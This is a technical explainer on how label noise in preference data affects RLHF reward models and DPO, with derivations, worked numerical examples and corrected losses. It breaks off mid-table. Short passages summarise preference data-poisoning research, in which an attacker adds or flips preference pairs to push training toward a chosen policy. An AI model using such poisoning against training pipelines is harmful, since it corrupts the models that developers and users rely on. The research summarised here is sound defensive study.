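# Label noise in preference learning: explicit reward models compared with direct preference optimization

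## How the two pipelines use a comparison, and what a wrong label does to each

Preference learning is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust a model using judgments about its output. A labeler, either a person or another language model, reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The marked response is called chosen and the other rejected, and the prompt, responses and label together form a preference pair. Developers rely on comparisons because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, therefore treats preference data as a proxy for a reward that no one can specify exactly.

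Some of the labels are wrong, and these errors are called label noise. The flip rate, ε, is the share of preference pairs with reversed labels.

Developers train on preference pairs in two main ways. In the two-stage pipeline, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate network, the explicit reward model, to score responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well, most often with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which drops the separate network and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods start from the same statistical model of how people choose.

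### From comparisons to a reward model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, a labeler prefers each with probability 0.50. If their rewards differ by 2.20, the probability of preferring the higher-reward response is 0.90, so one labeler in ten would still pick the other. The model includes this disagreement, so it doesn't count as error.

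To train an explicit reward model, developers usually take a copy of the language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on one pair is

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The second stage uses the fitted scores to train the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution π over responses. The objective is to maximize

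average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference policy, the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over responses the policy generates, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes departure from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

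### From the same objective to DPO

DPO follows from this objective by algebra. Since the KL term is itself an average over the policy's responses, the whole objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. Now define a new distribution, which reweights the reference policy by the reward:

πᵣ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of πᵣ, the objective is β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ πᵣ). Z(x) does not depend on the policy π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals πᵣ, so πᵣ is the best policy for the reward r. If one response's reward is higher than another's by Δ, its odds against the other under πᵣ are exp(Δ/β) times the reference odds.

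The formula is of little direct use, because nobody can sum over every possible response to compute Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log[πᵣ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is an expression in the policy and the reference policy alone. Putting it into the reward-model loss, with the trainable policy π in place of πᵣ, gives

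DPO loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]).

The implicit reward is β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. It is positive when training has made the response y more probable than it was under the reference policy π₀.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, DPO's implicit reward can match any reward function up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. The two pipelines would therefore produce the same policy, whatever the labels, if they had unlimited data, networks flexible enough to fit anything and perfect optimization. If wrong labels hurt one pipeline more, the cause must be limited data, limited networks, imperfect optimization or the responses each pipeline trains on. DPO trains the policy on responses in the dataset, while PPO trains it on new responses that the policy generates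 and the reward model scores.

### Kinds of wrong labels

Random flips are the simplest errors to study because they affect every preference pair with the same probability, whatever its content. Experimenters can produce them by reversing a fixed share of labels in an existing dataset.

Real labelers' error rates probably vary from pair to pair. Labelers probably make more mistakes when the responses are of similar quality or contain technical claims they can't check, and they may favor the longer response out of habit. When errors share a direction, such as favoring length, a network can learn that pattern as though it were a preference.

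Deliberate corruption differs from random label flips because an attacker chooses the errors for their effect. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) models an attacker who adds preference pairs to an existing clean dataset to push training toward a chosen policy. In its analysis of the two-stage pipeline without a KL penalty, an optimal attack can consist of copies of a single sample.

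### How random flips weaken a preference

Suppose that a share p of labelers would prefer response A to response B, and that random flips then strike at rate ε. The dataset records a preference for A when a labeler preferred A and the label survived, or when a labeler preferred B and the label flipped. The observed share is

(1−ε)p + ε(1−p).

With p = 0.90 and ε = 0.20, this comes to 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Of every hundred labels, 26 favor B. Eight of those match what the labeler thought and 18 are flips, but you can't tell which are which from the labels alone.

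The Bradley–Terry model turns shares into reward differences through the log-odds, log[p/(1−p)]. In the example they fall from 2.20 to 1.05, less than half. Weaker preferences lose proportionally less and stronger ones much more:

| Share preferring A, no flips | Share after 20% flips | Log-odds, no flips | Log-odds after 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
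| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the observed share preferring A cannot exceed 0.80, or the log-odds 1.39, even if every labeler prefers A. This kind of noise compresses large reward differences but doesn't reverse any of them as long as the flip rate is below one half. Corrected losses undo the compression when the flip rate is known. Errors that depend on the pair can reverse a preference. If labelers prefer A 60% of the time but 60% of the labels for this kind of pair are flipped, the observed share is 0.48, and collecting more labels of the same quality only increases confidence in the wrong answer.

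Label noise shrinks the learned gap between A and B in both pipelines. An explicit reward model that fits the noisy shares exactly gives A an advantage of 1.05, instead of the 2.20 it would learn from clean labels. A DPO policy that fits them exactly has the same gap in implicit reward. With β set to 1 to keep the numbers small, training on clean labels would multiply the reference odds of A over B by 9, while training on noisy ones would multiply them by about 2.8. The policy still moves in the right direction, but it stays closer to the reference policy, much as if the developers had chosen a larger β.

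Both losses have the form −log σ(m), where m is the reward margin, the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Training raises each pair's margin with a weight of 1 − σ(m), which is large when the current scores contradict the label. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important for DPO, because a version without it could make the language model degenerate. But it also gives a large weight to wrong labels when the scores are right. If the scores already give the better response a probability of 0.90, a correct label has a weight of 0.10 and a flipped one has a weight of 0.90 in the opposite direction, so one flipped label offsets nine correct ones. The two effects cancel when the predicted probability equals the observed share of labels favoring that response, flipped labels included, which is why the fit settles there.

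The arithmetic so far assumes many labels for each comparison, but preference datasets often hold just one. That label is either right or wrong, and with no 74 to 26 split to average for the pair, any averaging has to come from similar pairs. A flexible network trained for long enough can also overfit by memorizing the wrong label. The two pipelines may well differ in how well they average across similar pairs and how readily they memorize odd ones.

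### The buffering claim and its sources

One view in the literature, the buffering claim, is that a separate reward model averages out label errors before they reach the policy, while DPO fits the policy to them directly. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) make this claim in a revision of *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that covers work up to September 2025. They write that a separate reward model can learn general preferences and apply them to unfamiliar data, "effectively smoothing out noisy labels in the training data", and that the DPO policy overfits its training pairs, which makes it "highly sensitive to noisy data".

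Xiao and colleagues cite two papers for the smoothing. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, compared the pipelines on contextual bandits, toy problems in which a policy observes a state and picks one of a few actions, much as a language model receives a prompt and produces a response. In one experiment, they used 20 preference pairs and measured how far each learned policy's average reward fell below the best achievable. The shortfall was 0.087 for DPO and 0.069 for the two-stage method when the reward model and the policy used the same features of the problem, and 0.487 and 0.283 when the policy used different, less suitable features. Extra prompts without labels, which only the two-stage method can use, reduced its shortfall slightly further in both cases.

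These are real advantages for a separate reward model, but Li and colleagues did not corrupt any labels. Their reward model agreed with only 60% to 80% of its own training pairs, presumably because the labels came from Bradley–Terry probabilities and so included ordinary disagreement, but they never varied the amount of disagreement. Their theory, if anything, counts against the buffering claim. It bounds a policy's shortfall by a sum of errors, including the error in the estimated reward. Wrong labels would affect the bound through that term, which is the same size for the two-stage method and for methods like DPO. The bound for methods like DPO is looser only because it adds an error for training on a limited sample of responses.

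The other paper, *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024), is less relevant here. It trains a reward model to guide policies on kinds of text that have no preference labels. The procedure tunes a policy against the current reward model, checks how well that policy ranks the preference pairs, and changes the reward model to improve the ranking, which differs from the ordinary two-stage pipeline. Neither the training objective nor the convergence proof has a term for label errors, and Jia presents the experiments, on 22 held-out distributions, as a test of generalization to new data.

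The papers cited for DPO's supposed sensitivity have the same gap. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on the same preference data and compared how often each ranked a pair correctly. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate on unfamiliar data, by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. But the difficulty came from new prompts and responses, and no labels were reversed. Xiao and colleagues also cite a comparison of DPO and PPO by Xu and colleagues. Elsewhere in their survey, they say it found that DPO tends to exploit responses outside the training distribution.

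A network that has learned a general rule will probably do better on new prompts, and it may also override a stray label that contradicts the rule. But doing well on new prompts isn't evidence that the network has overridden wrong labels, so the buffering claim needs a direct test. The claim could be true because the explicit reward model recovers the true preferences from noisy pairs better than the implicit reward does, or because the second stage passes less of the remaining error on to the policy.

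### Ranking accuracy, reward margin and the quality of the output

A direct test also needs a definition of damage, because studies use at least three measures and a method can look robust on one but fragile on another.

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random flips in the training labels that cut a reward difference from 2.20 to 1.05 don't change which response scores higher, so with enough data they may hardly affect ranking accuracy. But a model that ranks 90% of clean pairs correctly will score only 74% if random flips have reversed a fifth of the held-out labels, by the same formula as before.

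The reward margin does shrink, so the same model looks much worse on this measure. That loss may not matter, because in the closed-form solution the policy depends on the reward difference divided by β, and developers can offset a uniform halving of the margins by halving β. Margins are also hard to compare across pipelines, since the implicit reward includes a factor of β and developers may rescale explicit rewards before the second stage.

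Neither measure shows what the trained policy generates. If the reference policy is 100 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one, and DPO training with β = 0.1 cuts that ratio to 10, the implicit reward favors the chosen response by 0.23. That counts as a correct ranking, but the policy is still ten times as likely to produce the rejected response. The margin can also grow while the chosen response becomes less likely, if the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor. Xiao and colleagues describe falling probabilities for chosen responses as a well-observed effect of DPO training. The lost probability goes to other responses, about which these pairs contain no information.

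The third measure is therefore the quality of the responses themselves, which researchers usually judge by how often an evaluator prefers them to a fixed competitor's. Lin and colleagues found that rewards with similar ranking accuracy can lead to responses of different quality. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, explicit and implicit rewards did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. Lin and colleagues then used each kind of reward to label fresh responses for two further rounds of DPO, starting from the same small model, which won 10.1% of comparisons against GPT-4 after its first DPO training. The win rate rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward model as labeler and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

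## Theory in which noise costs both pipelines the same

An example with one prompt and two responses, A and B, shows how the two pipelines can produce the same policy. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 0.50, and β is 1. Of 100 labels, 74 favor A, which is the expected number if 90% of labelers prefer A and 20% of the labels are then flipped at random.

In the two-stage pipeline, the reward-model loss depends only on the reward difference Δ = r(A) − r(B):

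−74 log σ(Δ) − 26 log σ(−Δ).

The loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.74, so Δ is about 1.05. The second stage multiplies the reference odds of A over B, here 1 to 1, by exp(Δ) = 0.74/0.26 ≈ 2.85. The resulting odds of 2.85 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.74.

In DPO, the equal reference probabilities cancel and the reward margin is log[π(A)/π(B)]. The logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability, so σ of this margin is simply π(A), and the loss is

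−74 log π(A) − 26 log(1 − π(A)).

This is also lowest at π(A) = 0.74. With clean labels, both policies would have reached 0.90, so the flips lower π(A) by 16 percentage points in each. The two policies stay equal when β changes. At β = 0.5, both pipelines square the odds, and both end at 0.89, compared with 0.99 for clean labels.

In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove the general result that, under random flips, the best explicit reward model and the best DPO policy both predict the share of observed labels favoring each response, including flipped labels. They also trained a reward model and a DPO policy on one simulated pair of responses whose clean labels would always agree. At flip rates of 20% and 40%, the uncorrected reward model's predicted preference settled near 0.8 and 0.6, and DPO's did the same.

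Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two pipelines are not equivalent when the reference policy favors the worse response too strongly for the reward to overcome. DPO can then reduce its loss while the policy still prefers the worse response. A uniform reference policy meets their condition for equivalence. But even when the reference policy's odds for A are 1 to 100, the calculation above gives both pipelines the same odds for A, 2.85 to 100. Neither policy prefers A, which is a serious problem, but label noise doesn't hurt one more than the other.

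### Linear models

Linear models are the simplest models in which label noise can average out across similar pairs. A linear model represents each response as a list of d numbers, its features φ(x, y), and computes the reward as a weighted sum, w·φ(x, y). The matching policy is log-linear, with π(y|x) proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)) for some weights θ. A language model fits this description if developers train only its last layer.

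*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) shows that both pipelines then reduce to the same logistic regression. Its input is z = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻), the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected response. The explicit reward margin is w·z. In DPO the normalizing sums cancel and the margin is β(θ − θ₀)·z, where θ₀ holds the reference policy's weights. Substituting w for β(θ − θ₀) makes the two loss functions identical, so the same labels give the same fitted weights ŵ.

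The second stage also introduces no difference between the pipelines, provided that it uses the usual KL penalty. Its optimal policy reweights the reference policy by exp(reward/β), which changes the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + ŵ/β, the same weights that DPO fits. If neither pipeline adds further regularization, both return the same policy from any finite dataset, whichever labels are wrong.

Because the regression has far fewer weights than there are preference pairs, it can't memorize each label, and other pairs with similar features limit the effect of a wrong label. This buffering comes from the small number of weights, so a log-linear DPO policy smooths its labels just as much as a linear reward model does.

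### Losses that correct for flips

Both pipelines minimize ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), where m is the reward margin, so a correction written in terms of m works in either one. A common choice is the conservative loss, also known as label smoothing, which trains partly on the reverse of every label:

conservative loss = (1−ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m).

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, called the DPO version conservative DPO, or cDPO. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) points out that this loss is biased, because its average over random flips differs from the loss on clean labels. In the example with 74 labels for A, the loss increases the compression. Smoothing at 20% turns the observed share of 0.74 into a target of 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.64, which is further from 0.90.

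They looked for a loss whose average over flips equals the clean loss. A label survives with probability 1−ε and flips with probability ε, and solving for a loss that averages out correctly gives

unbiased loss = [(1−ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1−2ε).

We can check this by weighting the formula by 1−ε and adding ε times the same formula with m and −m exchanged. The ℓ(−m) terms cancel, leaving ℓ(m). Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call DPO with this loss robust DPO, or rDPO. The same loss can also train an explicit reward model, which PPO then uses as usual. They call this pipeline rPPO and its counterpart with the conservative loss cPPO.

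Wang and colleagues correct the prediction instead. Their loss is, up to a constant, −log[(1−ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)], the negative log of the probability of seeing the noisy label. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered this expression and set it aside because its average also differs from the clean loss. However, that average is still minimized at the true preference. A true preference of 0.90 implies a noisy share of 0.74, which matches the dataset.

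The table compares the losses on this example, with ε set to 20%. The middle columns give the weight of a single label when the model already predicts the clean preference of 0.90. A positive weight pushes the model toward the response the label favors.

| Loss | Weight of a label for A | Weight of a label for B | Fitted preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Conservative (cDPO, cPPO) | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
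| Unbiased (rDPO, rPPO) | 0.43 | 1.23 | 0.90 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.90 |

With the unbiased loss, 74 labels with a weight of 0.43 and 26 with a weight of 1.23 both add up to about 32, so the opposing pushes balance at 0.90. At that point, the conservative loss gives labels for A a negative weight, so even correct labels push the model away from the right answer. Smoothing may still help a network that would otherwise memorize its labels, but it doesn't recover the clean preference.

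All of these corrections need a flip rate, which developers seldom know. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known rate in their theory and propose tuning it by cross-validation in practice. Wang and colleagues prove that setting the rate too high does no harm with their loss, but their analysis assumes that clean labels for a pair would always agree. If 10% of labelers really prefer B, a correction with too high a rate treats their votes as errors. When 74 of 100 labels favor A and the rate is set to 40%, the predicted share of noisy labels for A cannot exceed 0.60, so the fit moves toward certainty that A is better. This error is also the same in both pipelines.

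### The price in data

A corrected loss removes the bias, but it makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the flips shrink the observed share's distance from an even split from 0.40 to 0.24. To undo this, the correction has to divide by 0.6, or 1−2ε, and it magnifies sampling error by the same factor. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so matching the precision of clean data takes about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many:

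| Flip rate | Preference pairs needed to match 10,000 clean ones |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 16,000 |
| 20% | about 28,000 |
| 30% | about 63,000 |
| 40% | 250,000 |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive this multiplier for rDPO with log-linear policies. Its effect is also visible in the weights of individual labels. The unbiased loss adds ε/(1−2ε) to each label's weight from the uncorrected loss, which is an addition of 2 at a 40% flip rate. Every label, right or wrong, then has a weight between 2 and 3, and the model learns only from the small surplus of right labels.

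Zhou and colleagues argue that the factor 1/(1−2ε) in the error is unavoidable, at least for flip rates above about 27%. Their argument concerns the information left in the labels after the flips, so it applies to any method that learns from them, including training a separate reward model.

### Coverage and pessimism

Precise weights matter only if they lead to a good policy. Zhou and colleagues therefore bound each policy's shortfall, the amount by which its average true reward falls below that of a good comparison policy. They train with a version of the unbiased loss in both pipelines. For random flips alone, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

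two-stage shortfall ≤ √(d × κ_one) × N

DPO shortfall ≤ B × √κ_all × N

N = (1/γ) × 1/(1−2ε) × √[(d + log(1/δ))/n].

Here n is the number of preference pairs, d is the number of features and δ is the probability that the bound fails. B limits the size of the weights. Theorists usually let B grow like √d, so it roughly matches the √d in the two-stage bound. γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences the model allows. It is tiny when those differences can be large, because nearly unanimous labels give little information about how large the difference is.

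The flip rate ε enters both bounds through the same factor, 1/(1−2ε). The bounds differ in κ, which measures how well the dataset covers the kinds of responses a policy produces. A small κ means good coverage. κ_one is the value for the comparison policy alone, while κ_all is the worst value over every policy in the class and is often much larger.

This difference can still make noise hurt DPO more in absolute terms. Suppose that better coverage makes the two-stage bound 0.06 and the DPO bound 0.18 on clean labels. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplies both bounds by 1.67, to 0.10 and 0.30. The proportional increase is the same, but DPO's bound grows by 0.12 and the two-stage bound by 0.04. These are upper limits, so the actual shortfalls may be smaller, and DPO's may be the smaller of the two.

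The two-stage method in this theorem gets its better coverage term from pessimism. It keeps every set of reward weights that is statistically compatible with the data, scores each policy under the least favorable set, and picks the policy with the highest score. Suppose a dataset has thousands of comparisons between ordinary answers but only five in which one answer is in verse, and that all the labelers disliked the verse. At a 20% flip rate, the chance that at least three of the five labels now favor verse is about 6%. A method that relies on a single estimate of the reward may then start writing verse. A pessimistic method stays with ordinary answers because five labels are too few to rule out reward weights that penalize verse. It therefore needs good data only on the policy it should end up with.

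Ordinary PPO pipelines have no such rule. They use the reward model's scores without adjusting for uncertainty, and the KL penalty only keeps the policy near the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues also analyze a two-stage method that simply maximizes the estimated reward, and their guarantee for it requires data that covers every direction in feature space. With linear rewards and the usual KL penalty, the two-stage method produces the same policy as DPO, so it can't have a coverage advantage over DPO.

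DPO can also be made pessimistic. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes DPO's implicit reward so that it grows much faster when a response becomes far more probable than under the reference policy, and replaces the logistic loss with a squared error on the predicted preference. The method has no separate reward model, doesn't require linear models, and needs the data to cover only one good policy. Random label flips multiply its error bound by the same factor, 1/(1−2ε).

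Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, add the same safeguards to both pipelines. One is a form of pessimism. Another gives each preference pair an adjustable error term, with a penalty that keeps most terms at zero. A pair's fitted term becomes nonzero when the reward margin contradicts the label strongly enough. They prove that the two modified objectives have equivalent solutions, and that the equivalence of the ordinary pipelines is a special case.

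*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) concludes instead that a small share of corrupted labels causes a loss proportional to that share in DPO, but only to its square in a two-stage pipeline with a large enough reward model. That result rests on an additional assumption. An explicit reward model trained with the same loss function would also satisfy the paper's equation for DPO's fit to corrupted labels, so the noisy fit alone can't explain the difference.

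### What one flipped label does to the gradient

The same symmetry appears in a single training step. For a pair with margin m, the gradient of the loss is −(1−σ(m))∇m, where ∇m is the direction in parameter space that raises the margin fastest. If the label flips, the loss becomes −log σ(−m) and its gradient σ(m)∇m. Subtracting the original gradient leaves

change caused by the flip = [σ(m) + 1 − σ(m)] ∇m = ∇m.

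The model's confidence has dropped out, because the weights of a correct label and a flipped one always add up to 1.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove this identity for both pipelines:

| Model that learns from the labels | Change in the gradient when a label flips |
|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | ∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻) |
| DPO policy | β[∇log π(y⁺∣x) − ∇log π(y⁻∣x)] |

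In linear models these become z and βz, where z is again the difference in features. The extra β only reflects the units of DPO's weights, and it disappears if we describe the policy by β(θ − θ₀), as in the regression above. The change is then the same fixed vector in both pipelines throughout training, and the effects of several flips add up.

In a neural network, the change caused by a flipped label depends on the current parameters. DPO applies that change directly to the policy, while the two-stage pipeline applies it to the reward model. Yang, Xu and Lai caution that in the two-stage pipeline, the flip's effect on the final policy depends on the second stage, including the optimizer, the KL penalty and the kind of policy.

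### What the linear assumptions leave out

Linear models assume fixed features, whereas developers usually train many or all of a network's layers. The bounds are then too loose to be of much use. A model with 7 billion trainable parameters and 100,000 preference pairs has d/n = 70,000, and the square root of that, about 265, is far larger than any plausible shortfall. Such a network can also memorize individual labels, and the theory does not cover whether an explicit reward model memorizes fewer of them than a DPO policy.

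Ray Chowdhury and colleagues extend their analysis of rDPO to neural policies, but the bound on the error in the policy's parameters gains a term that doesn't vanish as the dataset grows. The term comes from the network's curvature, which is how its gradients change with its parameters, and part of it grows with the flip rate. Because the term is part of an upper bound, it doesn't prove that the error persists, but the analysis no longer establishes the large-data guarantee for the models that developers train.

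The pipelines match exactly only if the reward model and policy also have the same features and the second stage finds the best policy for the fitted reward. In practice, the reward model gives a whole response one score, while the policy assigns probabilities token by token, so a pattern that is easy for a network to represent in one form can be hard to represent in the other. PPO only approximates the best policy, using responses sampled during training, and developers often stop it early. The stopping point can determine how much of the reward model's error reaches the policy.

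## Arguments that the two pipelines regularize themselves differently

The results showing that label noise harms both pipelines equally hold only under ideal conditions, which training rarely meets. Several papers argue that in practice the two-stage pipeline has a safeguard that DPO lacks. Most of these papers address problems other than mislabeled pairs, so applying their arguments to label noise requires a further inference.

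### Reward models that stop short of their optimum

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider datasets in which every label for a pair favors the same response, as is always the case when a pair has only one label. The observed share of labels favoring the chosen response is then 1, which the Bradley–Terry model can match only with an infinite reward difference. Dividing that difference by β leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty is. DPO's loss keeps falling as the policy approaches that limit.

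An explicit reward model trained on the same pair has the same infinite optimum. But Azar and colleagues observe that in practice reward models are underfit and give finite scores, and that developers have found it important to regularize them. The second stage weighs this finite reward against the KL penalty, so β still controls how far the policy moves. DPO lacks this protection because it has no reward model to underfit.

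Wrong labels make the problem worse because a single wrong label looks as certain as a right one. If 80% of labelers prefer response A and the dataset holds one label, there is a 20% chance that the label favors B. Randomly flipping 20% of labels raises this chance to 32%. Suppose a pair's only label favors B, the reference policy gives each response a probability of 50%, and β is 1. At its optimum, DPO gives A a probability of 0%. If developers stop training a reward model when its margin in favor of B reaches 3, the best policy for that reward still gives A a probability of about 5%.

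One objection is that developers stop DPO early too, and Azar and colleagues concede that this curbs the overfitting. A DPO policy with an implicit reward margin of 3 also gives A a probability of about 5%. That probability approaches zero slowly because the weight on the pair has fallen to 0.05. With simple gradient descent, each further unit of margin takes almost three times as many steps as the one before. In the summarization experiments in *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained both their reward model and their DPO policy for a single pass over the preference data, which is far from the limit the argument describes.

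Azar and colleagues demonstrated the limit on a toy problem with three responses and one label for each of the three pairs. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the response that won both its comparisons, at every β they tried. They did not train a reward model on the same labels, so their claim that reward models underfit more than DPO policies rests on their account of common practice.

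They also prove that the two pipelines have the same optimal policy whenever the reward-model loss is minimized at finite rewards, even if the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Random flips with many labels per comparison meet this condition, because every observed share then lies between ε and 1−ε. So under random flips, the infinite optimum can make the pipelines differ only when a comparison has few enough labels to be unanimous by chance.

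*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) trains an explicit reward model but drops the reinforcement learning. It instead fits the policy's implicit reward to the reward model's scores on the existing data. This gives the policy a finite target for each pair, and the paper reports better robustness to variations in the quality of the preference data. The result supports Azar and colleagues' view that the explicit reward is a source of regularization, although here it works without PPO.

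### A loss with a finite target

Azar and colleagues blame the infinite rewards on the log-odds. In log-odds, raising a preference from 50% to 60% counts for as much as raising one from 99% to about 99.3%, and certainty is infinitely far away. Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), rewards the policy for the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. Like DPO, it trains directly on preference pairs:

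IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))², where h = log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)].

The quantity h is the DPO margin without its factor of β. The DPO loss always falls as h grows, whereas the IPO loss rises once h exceeds 1/(2β). The table shows the probability that remains for the better response in the earlier pair with one wrong label.

| β | DPO at its optimum | Reward model or DPO stopped at a margin of 3 | IPO at its optimum |
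|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 0 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 0.7% |

The last row weakens the case for underfitting as a safeguard. A finite reward margin protects the better response only if the margin is small relative to β, and at β = 0.1 a margin of 3 is already 30 times β. IPO does better but still gives the better response a probability below 1%.

When a comparison has many labels, IPO responds to random flips more evenly than DPO does. If a share q of the labels favors A, IPO's squared loss is minimized when the gap h equals the average of the opposing targets, (2q−1)/(2β). Flipping labels at rate ε multiplies 2q−1 by 1−2ε, so a 20% flip rate shrinks every gap to 60% of its clean size, for weak and strong preferences alike. Developers who know the flip rate could undo this by lowering β. With DPO, the gaps for strong preferences shrink much more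 than those for weak ones, so no single change to β restores them all. This argument doesn't cover single labels that a network memorizes, and only experiments can show how robust IPO is in practice.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) identifies a drawback of the finite target. If the reference policy's log-odds favor the rejected response by more than 1/(2β), a policy with zero IPO loss still gives that response the higher probability. At β = 0.1, this happens once the reference odds exceed about 148 to 1. This is a failure when the label is correct, but when the label is wrong, the same limit preserves the reference policy's strong and correct preference.

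### Outvoting a wrong label

A reward model might also resist wrong labels by pooling similar pairs. Suppose that ten pairs each set a polite answer against a rude one, that every labeler prefers the polite answer, and that two of the ten labels are flipped. A model with a single weight for politeness has the same margin m on all ten pairs. Its loss,

−8 log σ(m) − 2 log σ(−m),

is lowest at m = ln(8/2), or about 1.39. The margin is positive, so the model ranks all ten pairs correctly, including the two with wrong labels. A model with a separate weight for each pair fits every label and gets those two pairs wrong.

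Correct rankings don't necessarily produce a better policy. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the shared weight gives a policy that answers politely 80% of the time on every prompt. Separate weights, trained to their limit, give one that is always polite on eight prompts and never on the other two, which also averages 80%. The shared weight does better when β is smaller. At β = 0.5, its policy is polite 94% of the time, while the policy from separate weights still averages 80%.

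But a DPO policy also has shared features, and in the linear case correctly labeled pairs outweigh mislabeled ones in the same way. Whether the pipelines differ here depends on how much each kind of network shares between pairs.

Suppose that the first training step on a correctly labeled pair raises the margin of every similar pair by a and its own margin by a + b, where a is the shared effect and b is specific to that pair. A flipped label lowers these margins by the same amounts. In the example, the eight correct labels raise the margin of a mislabeled pair by 8a, and the two flipped labels lower it by 2a + b. The margin therefore moves in the right direction as long as b is less than 6a. With 100 similar pairs and the same flip rate, b has to be less than 60a.

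This protection fades as training continues, because the mislabeled pairs gain weight relative to the others until a flexible enough network memorizes their labels. Each pipeline's resistance to label noise therefore depends on its ratio of b to a and on when developers stop training. DPO's ratio may be higher if its updates are more specific to the exact tokens of a response. Experiments can test this by changing one component at a time.

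### Sparse rewards and limited models

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that DPO might need more data to find the shared pattern because a policy chooses tokens one at a time. Its probability for an early token must therefore also reflect how well the response is likely to continue.

For example, suppose that responses have two tokens and that only the second affects the reward, which is 1 for a good token and 0 for a bad one. The reference policy writes a good second token 50% of the time after first token F, and 10% of the time after first token G. The reward model has nothing to learn about the first token, but the best policy has to favor F because F leads to better continuations. At β = 1, the value of starting with F is log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.62, compared with log(0.1e + 0.9) = 0.16 for G. DPO must therefore learn to raise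 the log-odds of F over G by 0.46, which depends on the reference policy's token probabilities as well as on the reward.

Shi and colleagues prove a theorem about this for sparse rewards, in which only k of d features matter. They cite evidence that about 4% to 8% of the features are enough for an effective reward model. In their two-token construction, the reward for the first token is sparse, but the policy's weights for that token are dense because they include the value of the continuation. An estimator that looks for a sparse solution can therefore exploit the structure in the reward model but not in the policy. The table gives the rates for the average squared error in reward differences, omitting constants and minor terms. It also gives an example with 1,000 features, of which 50 matter, and a million preference pairs.

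| Method | Error rate with n pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
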